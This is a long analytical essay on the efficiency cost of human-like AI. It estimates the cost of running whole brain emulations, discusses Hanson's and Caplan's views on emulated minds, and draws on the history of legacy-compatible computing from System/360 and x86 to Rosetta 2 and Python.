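David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is outgrowing human examples. They believe that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system in mathematics, coding and science. Imitation can also pass on human errors. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it could have discovered its error only by testing its ideas against the world. Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

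Human data limits a system that only imitates, but not strictly. Lichess reports that each early version of Maia played better than the people it learned from. Each version chose the move that players at a given level make most often, so individual blunders tended to cancel out. This probably works less well for the strongest players, whose moves depend on calculation that a single pass through the network can't reproduce. Once a developer adds search or reinforcement learning, human examples determine only where the system starts. AlphaGo Lee, for example, started from human games and beat Lee Sedol.

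Starting from human text is by far the cheapest way to give a model general ability. The text already exists, it covers almost everything people do, and a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, a model may get a single reward after thousands of tokens, and one that started by producing random text would almost never earn any. Self-play replaced human data cheaply in Go and driving because a computer could simulate both. Nobody has a comparable simulator for a hospital or a court. Without a simulator, a program that needed a million attempts to learn to negotiate a contract would need a million real counterparties willing to negotiate with it while it learned.

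A language model that learned from human text therefore has a k below 1 compared with one that had to discover everything for itself, and competition gives developers no reason to stop using that text. But a developer can benefit from human text without keeping the model human-like. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought and expect systems that learn from experience to find better ones.

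The penalty term from Diplomacy can limit this drift. OpenAI used one in training InstructGPT, to keep the model close to an earlier version that had learned from human-written answers. Developers of reasoning models have found it less useful. ByteDance and Tsinghua University left the penalty out of DAPO, a training method they published in 2025, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway.

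## What it would cost to run an emulated human brain

A whole brain emulation would stay closer to a person than a model trained on human examples, because its developers would copy the brain itself instead of the behaviour it produces. The running cost depends mainly on how much of the brain's biology the emulation has to include.

### Copying a brain or matching its abilities

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulations from emulations. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if a user asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of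 the diarist's brain would either recall the event or report no memory of it.

A system that only has to match a brain's abilities doesn't have to work like a brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares ordinary AI models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of feathers and muscles.

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain at any cognitive task. In one method, he counted the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms. In another, he took a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, such as the retina, and scaled up the computing power needed for that part to the whole brain. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second (FLOP/s) would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. A single H100 chip can do about that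 many on dense blocks of numbers. But this estimate is for matching the brain's abilities, and emulating the brain itself could take far more computing power.

### How much detail an emulation needs

The simplest common model of a neuron adds up incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, and fires a pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. This takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, and can take more than a thousand operations per millisecond. Even more detailed models divide each neuron into compartments with separate voltages.

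Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time at several levels of detail.

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
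| Small molecules inside the cells | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The figure for spikes looks ten times too low, since the roadmap's inputs (10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10^19 operations a second. A tenfold error matters little in a table that covers 28 orders of magnitude.

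Nobody knows which level of detail is sufficient. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) describes Israeli and Dutch research that found single human neurons can do more complex computations than other mammals' neurons can. If those computations matter to how a person thinks, the simplest neuron models won't be good enough.

Zanichelli and colleagues use two reference scenarios. The cheaper one has the simplest kind of neuron. The other has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses (the connections between neurons) whose strength changes briefly with use. The roadmap's third level is much more detailed and assumed over 2,000 times as many compartments. Both scenarios leave out the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions and the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning. An emulation without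 those lasting changes couldn't form new memories, which would rule it out for most jobs.

### From operations to dollars

The more detailed scenario allows a rough estimate of the price of an hour of emulation:

1. Count every update. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and the simulation moves forward 10,000 times a second. Each step takes about 8 operations per synapse and 345 per neuron. The total is 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it.
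2. Skip the idle synapses. Suppose each neuron fires once a second on average. An event-driven simulation ignores a synapse until a spike arrives, then uses about 100 operations to bring it up to date. The synapses now need only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The neurons still need 3 × 10^17 because their voltages change continuously, so the total is about 3.2 × 10^17. Learning and the work of keeping track of spikes could raise it to 10^18.
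3. Fit the synapses into memory. At roughly 20 bytes each, they take up 3.4 million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding them all takes about 40,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce that to between 10,000 and 20,000.
4. Rent the chips. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. If the emulation runs at five times human speed, that pays for five hours of human work, at $8,000 each.

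The table shows how deleting synapses changes the result. The last column assumes that one copy of a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 chips.

| Synapse memory removed | Chips | Cost per hour | Copies of an AI model on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | $80,000 | 2,500–5,000 |
| About half | 20,000 | $40,000 | 1,250–2,500 |
| About three-quarters | 10,000 | $20,000 | 625–1,250 |

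The $40,000 figure is therefore based on the assumption that an emulation can lose half its synapse memory and remain the same person, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model. In an event-driven simulation most synapses are idle at any moment, so it might also be possible to save money by keeping some of them in slower, cheaper memory.

On these figures, skipping idle synapses can reduce the total by a factor of at most about 47, because the neurons' part of it stays the same. Zanichelli and colleagues put the saving at several orders of magnitude. Raising the assumed firing rate from one spike a second to seven increases the total only from 3.2 × 10^17 to 4.2 × 10^17, which the chips needed for memory could still handle.

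The level of detail affects the cost much more. At an H100's slower speed on scattered numbers, 10^18 FLOP/s would take about 17,000 chips, fewer than the 20,000 needed for memory. But if each neuron needed 100 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would need 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would take 100,000 chips and cost $200,000 an hour.

Five times human speed is also optimistic. At that speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each step. Updating the neurons would take about 12 microseconds, even with less precise arithmetic, so everything else, including communication between 20,000 chips, would have to fit into the remaining eight.

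An hour of emulated work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the rate of a senior professional who charges $200 an hour. The cost gap with AI is larger. If one copy of a leading model does as much work as one person, k is between 1,250 and 2,500 at human speed and between 250 and 500 at five times human speed. The true figure is probably higher, since a model usually writes faster than a person and one copy can serve many users at once. With a k of 250 or more, an emulation that competed for ordinary work would earn back almost none of the money spent on renting its chips.

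Cheaper hardware would make emulations more competitive with people. The roadmap estimated that memory per dollar grows tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate, the cost of running an emulation would fall from $40,000 to $200 an hour in about 11 years. But cheaper hardware would also make AI models cheaper, so k would stay the same.

### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already simulated networks as large as a human brain, though with very simple neurons. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak. Delivering spikes takes little arithmetic but requires fetching scattered data from memory, so much of the machine's computing power goes unused.

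Greater detail restricts the size. The Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues simulated a mouse's whole cortex in 2025, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. They used 145,728 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, about eight times as many as CerebroSim, for roughly a ten-thousandth as many neurons. (Fugaku's nodes are much less powerful than LineShine's.)

Brain simulations vary widely in speed relative to a real brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives the speed of Compass, an earlier IBM simulation, and *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model that ran on 14,012 graphics chips. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated patches of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex. Special hardware holds the speed record for a standard small circuit, and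 *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes that hardware as a recent breakthrough.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Seconds of computing per second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 |
| Digital human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 15 |
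| Small cortical circuit | 77,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.05 |

Only the small circuit ran faster than real time. At $2 per chip-hour, an hour of activity in the digital human brain would have cost about $1.8 million, even though its neurons were much simpler than those in the $40,000 estimate. Better software and newer chips might close that gap, but nobody has yet run a brain-sized model anywhere near human speed at that level of detail. Golosio and colleagues expect their software to handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the European supercomputer JUPITER, but that projection doesn't cover speed.

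None of the human-sized models copies a particular person's brain. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how strongly regions connect, then drew the individual synapses at random and kept them fixed. This let the program recreate synapses when it needed them instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. An emulation couldn't recreate its synapses this way, because a person's memories presumably depend on which synapses they have and how strong each one is.

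Copying a particular brain requires a map of its connections. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes the mapping of a male fruit fly's nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many.

### Hanson's age of emulations

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* extends his earlier argument about uploads to a whole society of emulations, or "ems". In his scenario, ems fill dense cities of computers, and most earn barely enough to cover the cost of running them. The economy doubles every month. Biological humans can no longer earn wages, but most live comfortably on their investments.

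In Hanson's scenario, emulated brains ("ems") dominate because they are the only human-level minds that anyone can copy. He expected emulations within roughly a century, and thought ordinary AI research would need two to four centuries to reach human level at its past rate of progress.

Some critics thought AI would overtake the ems almost immediately. Hanson replied that if ems arrived halfway through three centuries of AI progress, 150 years of progress would remain. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so those 150 years would correspond to ten doublings, which an em economy might complete in ten months. But ems would think so fast that these months would feel to them like at least ten centuries.

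AI progress has since undermined the premise that emulations come first. Language models already write software and solve mathematics problems, and their operators can copy them. No one can yet faithfully emulate even a roundworm, which has 302 neurons. Emulations would enter a market that already has cheaper, copyable workers. Hanson's reasoning about wages may still hold, but it would apply to AI models first.

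AI could also help researchers build emulations sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a system that reportedly makes checking a brain map 84 times faster. But the AI advances that make emulation research easier also give emulations stronger competitors.

Hanson's ems would also have to run at about 1,200 times human speed to live ten centuries in ten months. That leaves less than a tenth of a microsecond for each simulated step, but a message on LineShine takes about a microsecond to make one hop through the network. Ems that fast would need very different hardware or a much coarser model of the brain.

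### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan raised other objections on Econlib in 2016, most of which would apply even if emulations had arrived first. Hanson bases his predictions of how emulations would live on how people live now, but he expects employers to copy only a carefully chosen few. Caplan replies that employers would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. Most of Hanson's detail about emulated society would then be wrong, and emulations would differ little from other AI. If Caplan is right, competition could remove much of what is human about emulations through employers' choice of whom to copy.

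Caplan also thinks monthly economic doubling is wildly implausible, because planning rules, scarce resources and work that only biological humans can do would all slow growth. In a shorter Econlib summary, he says the economy will never double even once a year. Hanson had pointed to 3D printers that can make about half their own parts in three days, but a factory also needs land, permits and raw materials.

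A third objection is that ems might seize human property. Ems would live through millennia in one human year, so Caplan calculates that even a 0.5% chance of this per em generation would add up to about 40% per human year. That figure assumes roughly 100 generations. If ems lived through 1,000 subjective years per human year, with 25-year generations, there would be only 40 generations, but the risk would still be about 18%. Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because docile ems would pose no serious threat, so the first objection weakens the third.

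Caplan also objects that Hanson assumes, without argument, that ems are as human as anyone else, and therefore largely ignores biological humans. This objection matters for what people should want but has little effect on the cost of ems.

### Compressing an emulation

Compressing an emulation might make it affordable. If Carlsmith's estimate is right and 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for everything a brain can do, a compressed version might need 300 to 1,000 times less computing power than the event-driven emulation. At best, it could run on a single H100 for $2 an hour, less than almost any professional charges.

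A developer would compress an emulation by training a smaller network to imitate it. If the network could learn from the activity of each brain region, every second of emulation would provide a lot of training data. If it learned only from speech and actions, it would have the same problem as the model trained on a diary. Predicting how someone responds over the next few seconds is also much easier than predicting how their beliefs change over several years.

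A year of emulated experience for training data could cost $70 million to $350 million, at $8,000 to $40,000 for each of its 8,760 hours. A company could spread that cost over many copies, but it would have put an emulated person through a year of life just to collect data.

Another approach is to train a network on recordings from living brains. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a project that will collect these recordings over five years, and on doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. A network that only reproduced the recordings would be a simulation, not an emulation.

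Compression could reduce k from over a thousand to close to 1, but a company that only wants the work has no reason to keep the person's habits and memories in the network, and removing them would probably save more compute. A compressed emulation that kept them would still be at a disadvantage against AI that didn't have to resemble anyone.

### Editing an emulation for work

An employer who owned an emulation would want it to concentrate longer, rest less and exchange data directly with other software. Each change might raise its output while making it less like the person it came from. In the Econlib discussion, a reader suggested keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness. Hanson replied that we don't know of any part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while the rest kept working. He compares minds to old software that is easier to reuse whole than to rewrite.

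Small chemical changes alter how people think. Lack of sleep impairs memory, and common drugs can affect learning and emotion. Editing an emulation might therefore change it in ways its owner didn't intend. It would still have a brain-like design, but experience with ordinary people would be a less reliable guide to its behaviour, and much of the predictability that made copying a human brain attractive would be lost.

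Removing parts of the brain would not necessarily save much money either. In Feng and colleagues' model, about 70 billion of the 86 billion neurons lie outside the cortex, most of them in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. An emulation doing office work without a body might need less of the cerebellum. Removing part of it would greatly reduce the computing needed for neurons, but the number of chips would fall much less, because synapses determine how much memory an emulation needs and most of these cells are tiny and have few synapses.

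### Work for one particular person

Nothing cheaper can fully replace an emulation when a customer wants the judgement or memories of a particular person who is dead or unavailable. A model trained on the person's writing would be good enough for many purposes. But a company that wanted to know how its late founder would have judged a new problem, or a laboratory that needed a dead scientist's unrecorded knowledge, might pay for an emulation. They would also have to trust that the copying had preserved that judgement or knowledge.

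Running such an emulation all year at human speed would cost about $350 million, which only governments, very large companies and billionaires could afford. Running it part-time would be far cheaper, because its state could be kept in ordinary storage between sessions. The 20,000 chips hold 1,600 terabytes, which would cost about $380,000 a year to store at $20 a month per terabyte. Running the emulation for one hour a week would add $2.1 million a year. The total, about $2.5 million, is roughly what a large company pays a senior executive, so a few emulations could find work even with a k in the thousands.

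## What computing history shows about the cost of compatibility

Computer buyers have often accepted a less efficient design because it ran the programs they already owned. Legacy compatibility is the ability of a new system to work with programs, data or habits from an older one. Like a requirement that an AI system be readable or human-like, it limits designers and may require more compute. Sixty years of compatible computers therefore offer some evidence on whether such an inefficiency persists and whether competition eliminates the designs that have it.

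### IBM's System/360

In the early 1960s, IBM sold several families of computers that couldn't run one another's programs, so a customer who outgrew a small machine had to rewrite its software for a larger one. In April 1964, IBM announced System/360, a range of six models that shared an instruction set, the basic operations a processor can carry out.

The new instruction set matched none of IBM's older machines. If customers had to convert their programs anyway, they might choose a competitor's machine. A few months earlier, Honeywell had announced a computer that could run programs from IBM's popular 1401 after a translator called Liberator converted them.

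IBM used microcode to run old 1401 programs on its new System/360 machines. In most of these models, each instruction triggers a short sequence of simpler steps held in a special memory. IBM could add sequences for the 1401's instructions, so the programs would run unchanged.

Microcode is slower than circuits that carry out each instruction directly, and IBM used such circuits in some of its fastest models. An emulated program also ran more slowly than a version rewritten for the new machine would have. But the hardware had improved so much that 1401 programs usually ran faster on a small System/360 than on a 1401. 1401 emulation was optional, so mainly customers with old programs paid for it.

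Customers eventually rewrote or retired their 1401 programs, and that layer of compatibility disappeared. The System/360 instruction set survived, and IBM's current mainframes can still run many application programs written for it in the 1960s.

### How x86 lost most of its penalty

The x86 instruction set, which Intel introduced in 1978, is still the basis of most PCs. Its instructions vary in length, and some do several jobs at once. Arm's *The final ISA showdown* explains that complex instruction sets date from a time when memory was scarce and compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into machine instructions, were primitive. "Programmer-friendly" instructions helped with both problems, so some of the complexity was originally there to make programmers' work easier.

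In the 1980s, rival designers switched to small sets of simple instructions, an approach called RISC. In a 1991 comparison, a VAX, a computer with complex instructions, needed on average 2.7 times as many clock cycles as a similar RISC machine to run the same programs. Digital, which made the VAX, later replaced it with a RISC design, the Alpha. In 1995, however, Intel's Pentium Pro achieved 80% to 90% of the performance of an Alpha chip, or a k of about 1.1 to 1.25. The Alpha was still more than twice as fast on heavy scientific calculations.

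Intel had closed most of the gap with a decoder that splits each x86 instruction into simpler operations, which the rest of the processor handles much as a RISC chip would. Later chips also store these operations, so they don't have to decode the same loop repeatedly.

Blem, Menon and Sankaralingam (2013), in *Power Struggles*, tested whether any penalty remained. They ran 26 programs on two x86 chips from Intel and two chips from ARM, the most successful RISC family. Excluding a few extreme programs, ARM's simpler chip needed on average 1.2 to 1.5 times as many cycles as Intel's simpler chip, and ARM's more advanced chip needed 1.7 to 2.5 times as many as Intel's. The compatible design was therefore ahead, but Blem and colleagues traced the differences to features unrelated to the instruction set, such as how many instructions a chip can start at once and how well it predicts which instructions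 come next.

Intel's advanced chip used more energy than its ARM counterpart because Intel had built it for speed. Intel's simpler chip used about 20% less than the ARM one. The researchers judged the instruction set's effect on energy use insignificant, but they might have missed small effects because they couldn't measure the decoder separately and the chips came from different manufacturing processes. *ISA Wars* (Blem et al., 2015) reached the same conclusion with seven machines and three instruction sets.

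Hirki, Ou and colleagues (2016) later measured the decoder's power use in *Empirical Study of the Power Consumption of the x86-64 Instruction Decoder*. They wrote programs too large for the store of translated instructions, which kept the decoder working, and found that it used 3% to 10% of the processor's power. Compared with a chip that needed no decoder at all, k for energy would be 1.03 to 1.11. It would be lower against real rivals, because they need decoders too.

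The penalty became small partly because the decoder stayed nearly the same size while the chips around it grew. It is still large on very small chips. Blem and colleagues call the overhead of full x86 "clearly untenable" for a microcontroller that runs on a few thousandths of a watt. Guide Labs' concept module likewise takes up a smaller share of larger language models. A constraint's relative overhead shrinks with scale if it adds a fixed part to a system, but not if it changes every connection, as in the weight-sparse models.

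### Itanium and the cost of a clean break

Intel itself tried to replace x86 with Itanium, a 64-bit design it developed with Hewlett-Packard in the 1990s. Itanium could address far more memory than the 32-bit x86 chips of the time. It relied on the compiler to determine in advance which instructions could run at the same time, so the chip didn't have to. The first version went on sale in 2001, years late, and ran x86 programs slowly.

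AMD, Intel's main competitor in x86 chips, added 64-bit instructions to x86 instead. Its Opteron processor of 2003 ran existing 32-bit programs at full speed, so a customer could buy the new chip and change the software later or not at all. Intel adopted compatible instructions in 2004 and shipped its last Itanium chips in 2021.

Itanium offered buyers very little in return for giving up compatibility with x86, which was no longer far behind in performance. Compilers often couldn't predict how long data would take to arrive from memory, so Itanium's theoretical advantage rarely appeared in ordinary programs. Its failure therefore doesn't show that buyers will accept a large performance penalty to stay compatible.

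Itanium also shows that lock-in can keep a design in production after it has lost to competitors. HP had customers whose software ran only on its Itanium servers, and court documents revealed that HP had agreed to pay Intel about $690 million to keep developing and making the chips until 2017.

Removing even the unused parts of x86 has proved difficult. A modern x86 chip starts up in the same state as the 8086 of 1978 and switches through several modes before reaching 64-bit mode. In 2023, Intel proposed X86S, a simplified version that would have started directly in 64-bit mode and dropped 16-bit addressing and other features that modern software doesn't use, while still running 32-bit applications. In *Simpler x86 Coming Soon*, the analyst Gwennap reported that Intel was already designing the changes into a processor, and expected them to make chips simpler to design and test.

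Intel abandoned the plan in December 2024 after hearing from other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Intel terminates x86S initiative* explains that Intel and AMD make nearly all x86 chips, so a change by one risks splitting the standard. Two months earlier, Intel and AMD had set up an advisory group to agree on changes, with members including Google, Microsoft and Dell (Intel, 2024). Any of these companies has a reason to object if one of its customers needs an old feature, and removing the feature saves little.

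### ARM's share and Apple's switch

ARM chips have nevertheless taken a large part of the data-centre market. According to the research firm IDC, servers without x86 processors, most of which use ARM, made up 44.8% of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*). Revenue from these servers grew 146% in a year, compared with 16.1% for x86 servers (Gibson, 2026, *Server revenue hits new record high*). Their share was slightly higher in the first quarter, at 47.9% (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter*).

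Revenue exaggerates ARM's success, because most of the money is spent on AI servers whose graphics chips do nearly all the computing. According to IDC figures reported by 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, first-quarter revenue from servers with such accelerators was $53.0 billion for ARM and $34.6 billion for x86. Subtracting these from the total market leaves about $35 billion for ordinary servers, including about $6 billion, or 16%, for those without x86. This estimate is rough because the figures come from two IDC surveys that may count differently.

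ARM has a stronger position among the largest cloud companies, which write much of their own software and can recompile it for a new chip. ARM itself says it has passed half of that market (Wang 2026, *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*). But unit sales of x86 server processors still rose by 20% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*, and IDC's *Servers Market Insights* says that AI agents are adding to demand for standard x86 servers.

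ARM's share of laptops is probably between a tenth and a fifth. Most of that share is Apple's, whose Macs make up roughly a tenth of PC sales and have all used ARM-based chips since 2023.

Apple made the switch from x86 practical with Rosetta 2, which translates x86 programs for the new chips. It converts most of a program before the program first runs and saves the result, so most of the translation happens only once. Apple also gave its chips a mode that orders memory operations the way x86 does. Without it, the translator would have had to insert many extra instructions.

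In early tests with Geekbench, a set of everyday computing tasks, Apple's M1 chip had a single-core score of about 1,690 with the native version and 1,310 with the translated x86 version, a slowdown factor k of about 1.3. A new chip more than 30% faster than the old one can therefore run old programs at least as fast as the old chip did. The M1 ran the translated test faster than any Intel Mac ran the original.

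This overhead affected only users with old programs, and only until the developers released new versions. Apple plans to keep Rosetta as a general tool through macOS 27, the 2026 version of its operating system, and afterwards only for some older games. In this case, compatibility was a temporary measure that made it easier to abandon the old design for a different one.

### Why slow, readable code spread

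Programming languages can carry a much larger penalty, and competition didn't remove it. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers with a short program in Python, a language popular for being easy to read and write. The program took about seven hours to run. They then rewrote it step by step to suit the computer.

| Version | Seconds | Speed relative to Python |
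|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 47 |
| C, using all 18 processor cores | 70 | 366 |
| Work divided to reuse data in fast memory | 3.8 | 6,727 |
| Compiler handles several numbers at once | 1.1 | 23,224 |
| The same, with instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 | 62,806 |

All seven versions do about the same arithmetic, so the entire difference in speed comes from how efficiently they use the machine. Switching from Python to C accounts for a factor of 47, and fitting the program to the hardware accounts for the remaining factor of about 1,300.

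Few Python users lose anything like that much. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) warns that the task gives "very exaggerated results" because plain Python is completely unsuited to it. In practice, a programmer would call a library with a single line of Python. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* notes that such libraries are fast because they are written in compiled C and C++. People read and write the Python, while the compiled code does the heavy calculation. Developers train large language models in the same way.

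People who run slow Python usually do so because their time costs more than the computer's. Suppose a computer rents for $2 an hour, a programmer earns $100 an hour, and the fast version takes ten hours to write. The slow version costs about $14 a run and the fast one almost nothing, so the $1,000 spent on rewriting pays off only after about 70 runs. A scientist who needs the result once should use the slow program, even though its k is over 60,000.

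In this case, competition favored the lowest total cost of getting a job done, and compute was a tiny part of that cost. Compute is a far larger part of the cost of a model that serves millions of people.

### When AI writes the code

AI removes much of the reason for tolerating slow code. If an AI system can write and test the fast version of the program for $5, the rewrite saves money on the first run. But programmers can keep the readable version if software translates it into fast code. MIT's *Python-based compiler achieves orders-of-magnitude speedups* describes Codon, which compiles Python code directly for multiple processor cores or graphics chips. An x86 chip does something similar when it translates old instructions into simpler ones before running them.

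AI systems also spend computation on features of code that exist for human readers. Indentation and line breaks show people how a program is organised, but a language model has to process them as extra tokens. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025), Pan and colleagues removed this formatting from code in four languages and asked ten models to fill in missing pieces. The models did about as well as before, with 24.5% fewer input tokens on average. Formatted code therefore has a k of about 1.3 for input. With further training or suitable instructions, models could also shorten the code they wrote by up to 36.1% without making it less correct, which corresponds to a k of almost 1.6 for output.

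An operator can use both versions. Pan and colleagues built a tool that strips the formatting before the model reads the code and restores it afterwards for people. The tool is an ordinary program that uses negligible compute, so k for keeping formatted code available to people is close to 1.

Names and comments are harder to remove because models use them too. Models learned from code that people wrote for each other, so a variable name like "unpaid_invoices" is as useful to them as to a programmer. A language designed only for machines would also start with no examples for models to learn from. In 2024, Sun and colleagues tried a compromise, a version of Python with a more compact grammar, which used 10% to 14% fewer tokens. That saving is too modest to be a good reason to give up a notation that millions of people can read, especially since a program can convert between the two.

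Working through screens hinders agents more than formatting does. On a website built for people, an agent has to look at each page, decide where to click and wait for the next page. An API lets it request the same data or action directly. In *Beyond Browsing* (2024), Song and colleagues compared the two on copies of real websites. Agents completed about 15% of tasks using only the browser, 29% using APIs and 39% when they could use both.

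Agents have become much better at using screens since then, so the difference in success has probably shrunk, but they still have to process every page. Suppose a booking takes 20 pages at 1,500 tokens each, or two API requests at 1,000 tokens each. Using the screen then takes 15 times as many tokens, so k is 15.

Screen interfaces persist partly because the agent's operator bears that penalty, while the website's owner decides whether to offer an API. An owner who earns money from advertising, or who wants to keep rivals' agents away, may prefer not to. The owner also has to maintain the human version as long as some customers are people. Since 2024, many companies have adopted shared standards for connecting models to tools, so agents can increasingly use either a screen or a direct connection. Screens will most likely remain for people and handle a falling share of the traffic.

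### Lock-in and its limits

Economists have long disagreed about how inefficient a design can be and still survive through lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a standard that others use. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard had survived this way. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David cited US Navy experiments in which the time saved with a rival layout, Dvorak, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

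Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. The Navy study had serious flaws, and Dvorak himself may have been involved in it. A more careful government test in 1956 found no benefit from retraining. They also argued that someone can make money by ending a wasteful standard. If retraining had paid for itself in ten days, any large office could have done it and kept the savings.

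Their second argument works well for typists in one office, but less well when a design's value depends on what everyone else uses. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in the mid-1980s that users may then all wait for others to move first. Suppose a new system is worth $14 to each user and the old one $10, and sharing a system with everyone else is worth another $8. If everybody switched, each would have $22 instead of $18. But a user who switched alone would have only $14, so nobody would want to go first unless they trusted the others to follow.

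If a translator lets the first user keep $6 of the $8 benefit, switching alone is worth $20, so the user switches without waiting for anyone else. Rosetta 2 did this for Mac owners. Apple could also avoid much of the waiting because it controlled the chips, the computers and the operating system, whereas Intel needed AMD and the software companies to agree to X86S.

Lock-in also has a limit that we can express in terms of k. Let c be the yearly cost of running the efficient system, T the number of years the owner plans to keep it and W the cost of switching. If we ignore other differences, staying with the old system is cheaper when

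(k − 1) × c × T < W

Suppose a new system would cost $1 million a year to run for ten years, and switching to it would cost $20 million. The old system then survives even if it costs up to three times as much to run. If switching costs $2 million, the old system survives only if it costs at most 1.2 times as much to run. Heavy use raises running costs and therefore the savings from switching, which is why lock-in can protect a bank's rarely changed accounting program much better than it protects the software behind a popular chatbot.

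### Hanson's argument that human minds are legacy software

Hanson uses the history of software to argue that human-like minds could last. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines an older Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016. The engineer should hope that Microsoft's systems stay dominant, because later programs would then have to fit the engineer's work. If Apple's or Google's systems took over, their designers would start again and replace that work.

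Hanson treats human minds and ordinary software as two competing frameworks of this kind. Jobs, firms, laws and languages all fit human minds. If ordinary software replaces people directly, its designers will have little reason to keep those arrangements. If emulated brains come first, they can take over people's existing roles, and society will keep building systems that fit human minds. Hanson (2016) adds in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that engineers would gradually learn to separate and modify parts of emulated brains, and might reuse some of them in ordinary software. He accepts that ordinary software might eventually displace emulations too, but expects that change to be more gradual and to preserve more of what is human.

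In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares a brain emulation to an emulator that makes a new computer behave like an old one, so that old software runs without anyone having to understand it. IBM's customers kept their 1401 programs running this way.

The analogy depends on why compatible designs survived, and the size of the penalty isn't enough to explain that.

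| Compatible design | Penalty (k) | Who paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1401 programs on System/360 | Hidden by faster hardware | Owners of old programs | Gone after the programs were |
| VAX | About 2.7 in cycles | All its users | Replaced |
| x86 | Near 1 on large chips | All its users, slightly | Survives |
| x86 programs on Apple's chips | About 1.3 | Owners of old programs | Being withdrawn |
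| Plain Python | Up to 60,000 | Whoever runs the program | Survives for light work |

The designs that lasted either reduced the penalty of compatibility to almost nothing or kept it out of the most demanding computation. In both cases, engineers replaced the internal design and kept the interface. Today's x86 processors still accept the instructions of 1978, but their circuits have almost nothing else in common with the originals. By analogy, language, contracts and screens could outlast human-like thinking, because an efficient AI system can learn to use all of them.

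An emulated brain is the opposite case, because its owner would be preserving the internal workings. Estimates of k for running one are 250 or more, and the penalty would apply to all of its work. An emulation might survive as IBM 1401 programs did, for the few customers who need that particular mind, but that is no reason to expect human minds to remain the general standard.

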